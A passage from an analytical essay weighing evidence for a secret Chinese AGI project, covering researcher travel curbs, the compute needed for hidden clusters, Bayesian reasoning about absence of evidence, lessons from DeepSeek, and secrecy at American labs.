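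Another possible sign of unpublished research is that researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. There seems to be no well-documented case like this in Chinese AI. One researcher's absence from journals means little, because people also stop publishing when they become managers or join companies. A halt in publishing by dozens of leading researchers from several laboratories in the same year would be much harder to explain.

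Travel restrictions are the newest sign. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* carries a May 2026 Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that government agencies had begun requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies to get approval before going abroad. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority, but it was unclear how many were affected. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) relies on the same Bloomberg report, so it does not independently confirm the story. In September, according to a summary published elsewhere, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission.

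Border rules that took effect that month go further. According to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), officials can block the exit of people who have broken technology trade rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Officials do not always have to tell those people about the ban. The CAC said the rules were aimed at illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers.

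These restrictions show that officials see AI experts as a strategic asset, but fear of losing technology and talent is enough to explain the new rules. Beijing has long limited travel by professors, executives of state companies and nuclear scientists, and it had recently made Meta undo its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. If officials were protecting a secret AGI project, they would probably also restrict what leading laboratories publish, yet DeepSeek still releases its model weights and technical reports.

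### How large a project could stay hidden

The table shows what different numbers of chips could do if each H100 sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Power use is scaled down from the 130-megawatt figure, and the share of China's chips is based on Epoch AI's central estimate of 2 million H100-equivalents.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Share of China's chips | Time to match Grok 4's training compute |
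|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 5% | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 0.5% | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 0.05% | 40 years |

A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could therefore train a model on the scale of the largest American models of 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out such a cluster, but says it would be difficult to conceal. China's chip shortage makes concealment harder still. If the government took 5% of the country's chips from companies that already have too few, many people would know. The government could use smuggled chips instead, but would have to collect them from many sellers or owners.

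Even then, the project would have only about a seventeenth of OpenAI's computing power, so it would need much better algorithms to get ahead. Beijing also limits H200 imports, which makes little sense if it has a secret project that needs chips, unless the project uses Huawei chips. Chinese developers have been slow to adopt those for training.

Smaller research on algorithms could easily go unnoticed. The Shanghai Innovation Institute's search for new network architectures took about 20,000 GPU hours, which 100 chips could complete in just over eight days. They would draw about 130 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to distinguish the site from an ordinary office or factory. A small team could also make unnoticed progress on continual learning, the step that Liang Wenfeng considers missing.

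Such a team would probably become easier to detect as it got closer to AGI. Methods that work on tiny models often help much less at larger sizes, so the team would need to test its methods on bigger models, and eventually it would probably need a large cluster. But if the new method needed very little computing, outsiders might learn of it only when someone used the result.

### What it means to find nothing

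Outsiders have found no central AGI project in China. This is stronger evidence that none exists if they would have been likely to find one. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose the chance of a secret project is 10% before anyone looks, and such a project would leave no public trace half the time. Out of 1,000 hypothetical cases, China has a project in 100, and 50 of those leave no trace. The other 900 have no project and, for simplicity, no misleading traces. Outsiders therefore find nothing in 950 cases, 50 of which have a project, so finding nothing lowers the chance from 10% to about 5.3%.

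If c is the probability that a project would leave no trace, the formula is:

chance of a project after finding nothing = 0.1c / (0.1c + 0.9)

| Chance that a project leaves no trace | Chance of a project after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 9.9% |

If the government could hide a project 99% of the time, outsiders would learn almost nothing from finding no evidence of one. But finding no evidence would never raise the chance that a project exists above the original 10%, so people who think Beijing can hide anything cannot use the lack of evidence to argue that there is one.

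Checking more signs helps only a limited amount, because the same effort can hide several of them. A security service that hid a project's power supply would probably hide its hiring too. If five checks were independent and a project had a 50% chance of escaping each, it would escape all five only about 3% of the time, and finding nothing would lower the chance that a project exists to about 0.3%. Because the checks are not independent, the actual chance would be higher.

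A suspicious sign can also appear when there is no project. Suppose China would have a 50% chance of imposing strict travel limits if it had a project and a 20% chance if it didn't. Seeing those limits would raise an initial 10% estimate that a project exists to about 22%. If the limits were equally likely either way, the estimate would stay at 10%. Beijing has good commercial reasons to limit travel anyway, so the real effect is probably small.

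### Two lessons from DeepSeek

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised many people in the West, but researchers have drawn opposite lessons from it. Hannas and colleagues think it showed that the United States and its allies have no reliable way to follow Chinese work on AI. They also think the Chinese government understands foreign science much better than the US government understands Chinese science.

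Hannas was once the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, so his opinion deserves weight. But the only source he and his colleagues cite for this claim is a paper he and Chang published in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. They have also long called for more resources for this kind of tracking. The claim may well be right, but outsiders cannot judge how good the classified tracking is.

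Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress. Her only example is DeepSeek, whose release of R1 led to talk of a "Sputnik moment" and a sharp fall in American technology shares. Later analysis suggested that extending existing trends could have predicted the model's performance. She compares this with the Manhattan Project, where exaggerated estimates of German progress helped to justify taking greater risks. She wants the people who assess China's progress to be separate from those who build American AI, because the builders might exaggerate the threat to justify moving faster.

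A single case cannot show whether Western observers usually underestimate or overestimate China. They may have done both with DeepSeek, by paying too little attention before January 2025 and overreacting afterwards. Hannas and colleagues may have overreacted when they said its success confirmed that China and the United States are racing to build AGI. One of their sources is DeepSeek's statement that it wants to make AGI a reality, which shows only what one company wants. Sam Altman overestimated China earlier, when he claimed in 2017 that it already had an "AGI Manhattan Project".

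Much of the information about DeepSeek was public before the panic. Liang Wenfeng had talked about AGI in his May 2023 interview and complained about the chip ban in 2024. In November 2024 DeepSeek let users try a preview of its R1 reasoning model. In December it released V3 with a technical report that gave the model's size, its training data and the calculation behind its low cost. Outsiders still did not know how many chips DeepSeek had in total or how good the finished R1 would be.

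The surprise therefore came mostly from failing to read what DeepSeek had published and take it seriously. More people who can read Chinese and understand machine learning would help prevent another such surprise, but they would be much less help in finding a project that published nothing.

### The same standard for American laboratories

American laboratories are also secretive, and often disclose less about their models than Chinese laboratories do. DeepSeek's technical reports, for example, are far more informative than xAI's vague statements about Grok 4. Tang Jie's warning about the gap between Chinese and American models was also based on American laboratories' secrecy about their models.

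For a time, the American government had better information than the public. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report plans to train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of safety tests. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took less than a tenth of that compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse describes its reporting requirement as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI development.

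DeepSeek and OpenAI are both silent about their next models, and ordinary commercial secrecy explains this much better than a secret race does. Military secrecy is no better as evidence of such a race, because China and the United States both classify their most sensitive programmes.

The main difference is that a secret project is more likely to come out in the United States than in China. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests using whistleblowers to help find hidden data centres. An American engineer who exposed a secret project could face prosecution, but could turn to Congress, the courts or an independent press. A Chinese engineer would have far less protection and might not be able to leave the country. Suppose each country had a 10% chance of having a secret project, and that such a project would stay hidden 50% of the time in the United States and 90% of the time in China. Finding no evidence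 of one would then lower the chance to 5.3% for the United States, but only to 9.1% for China.
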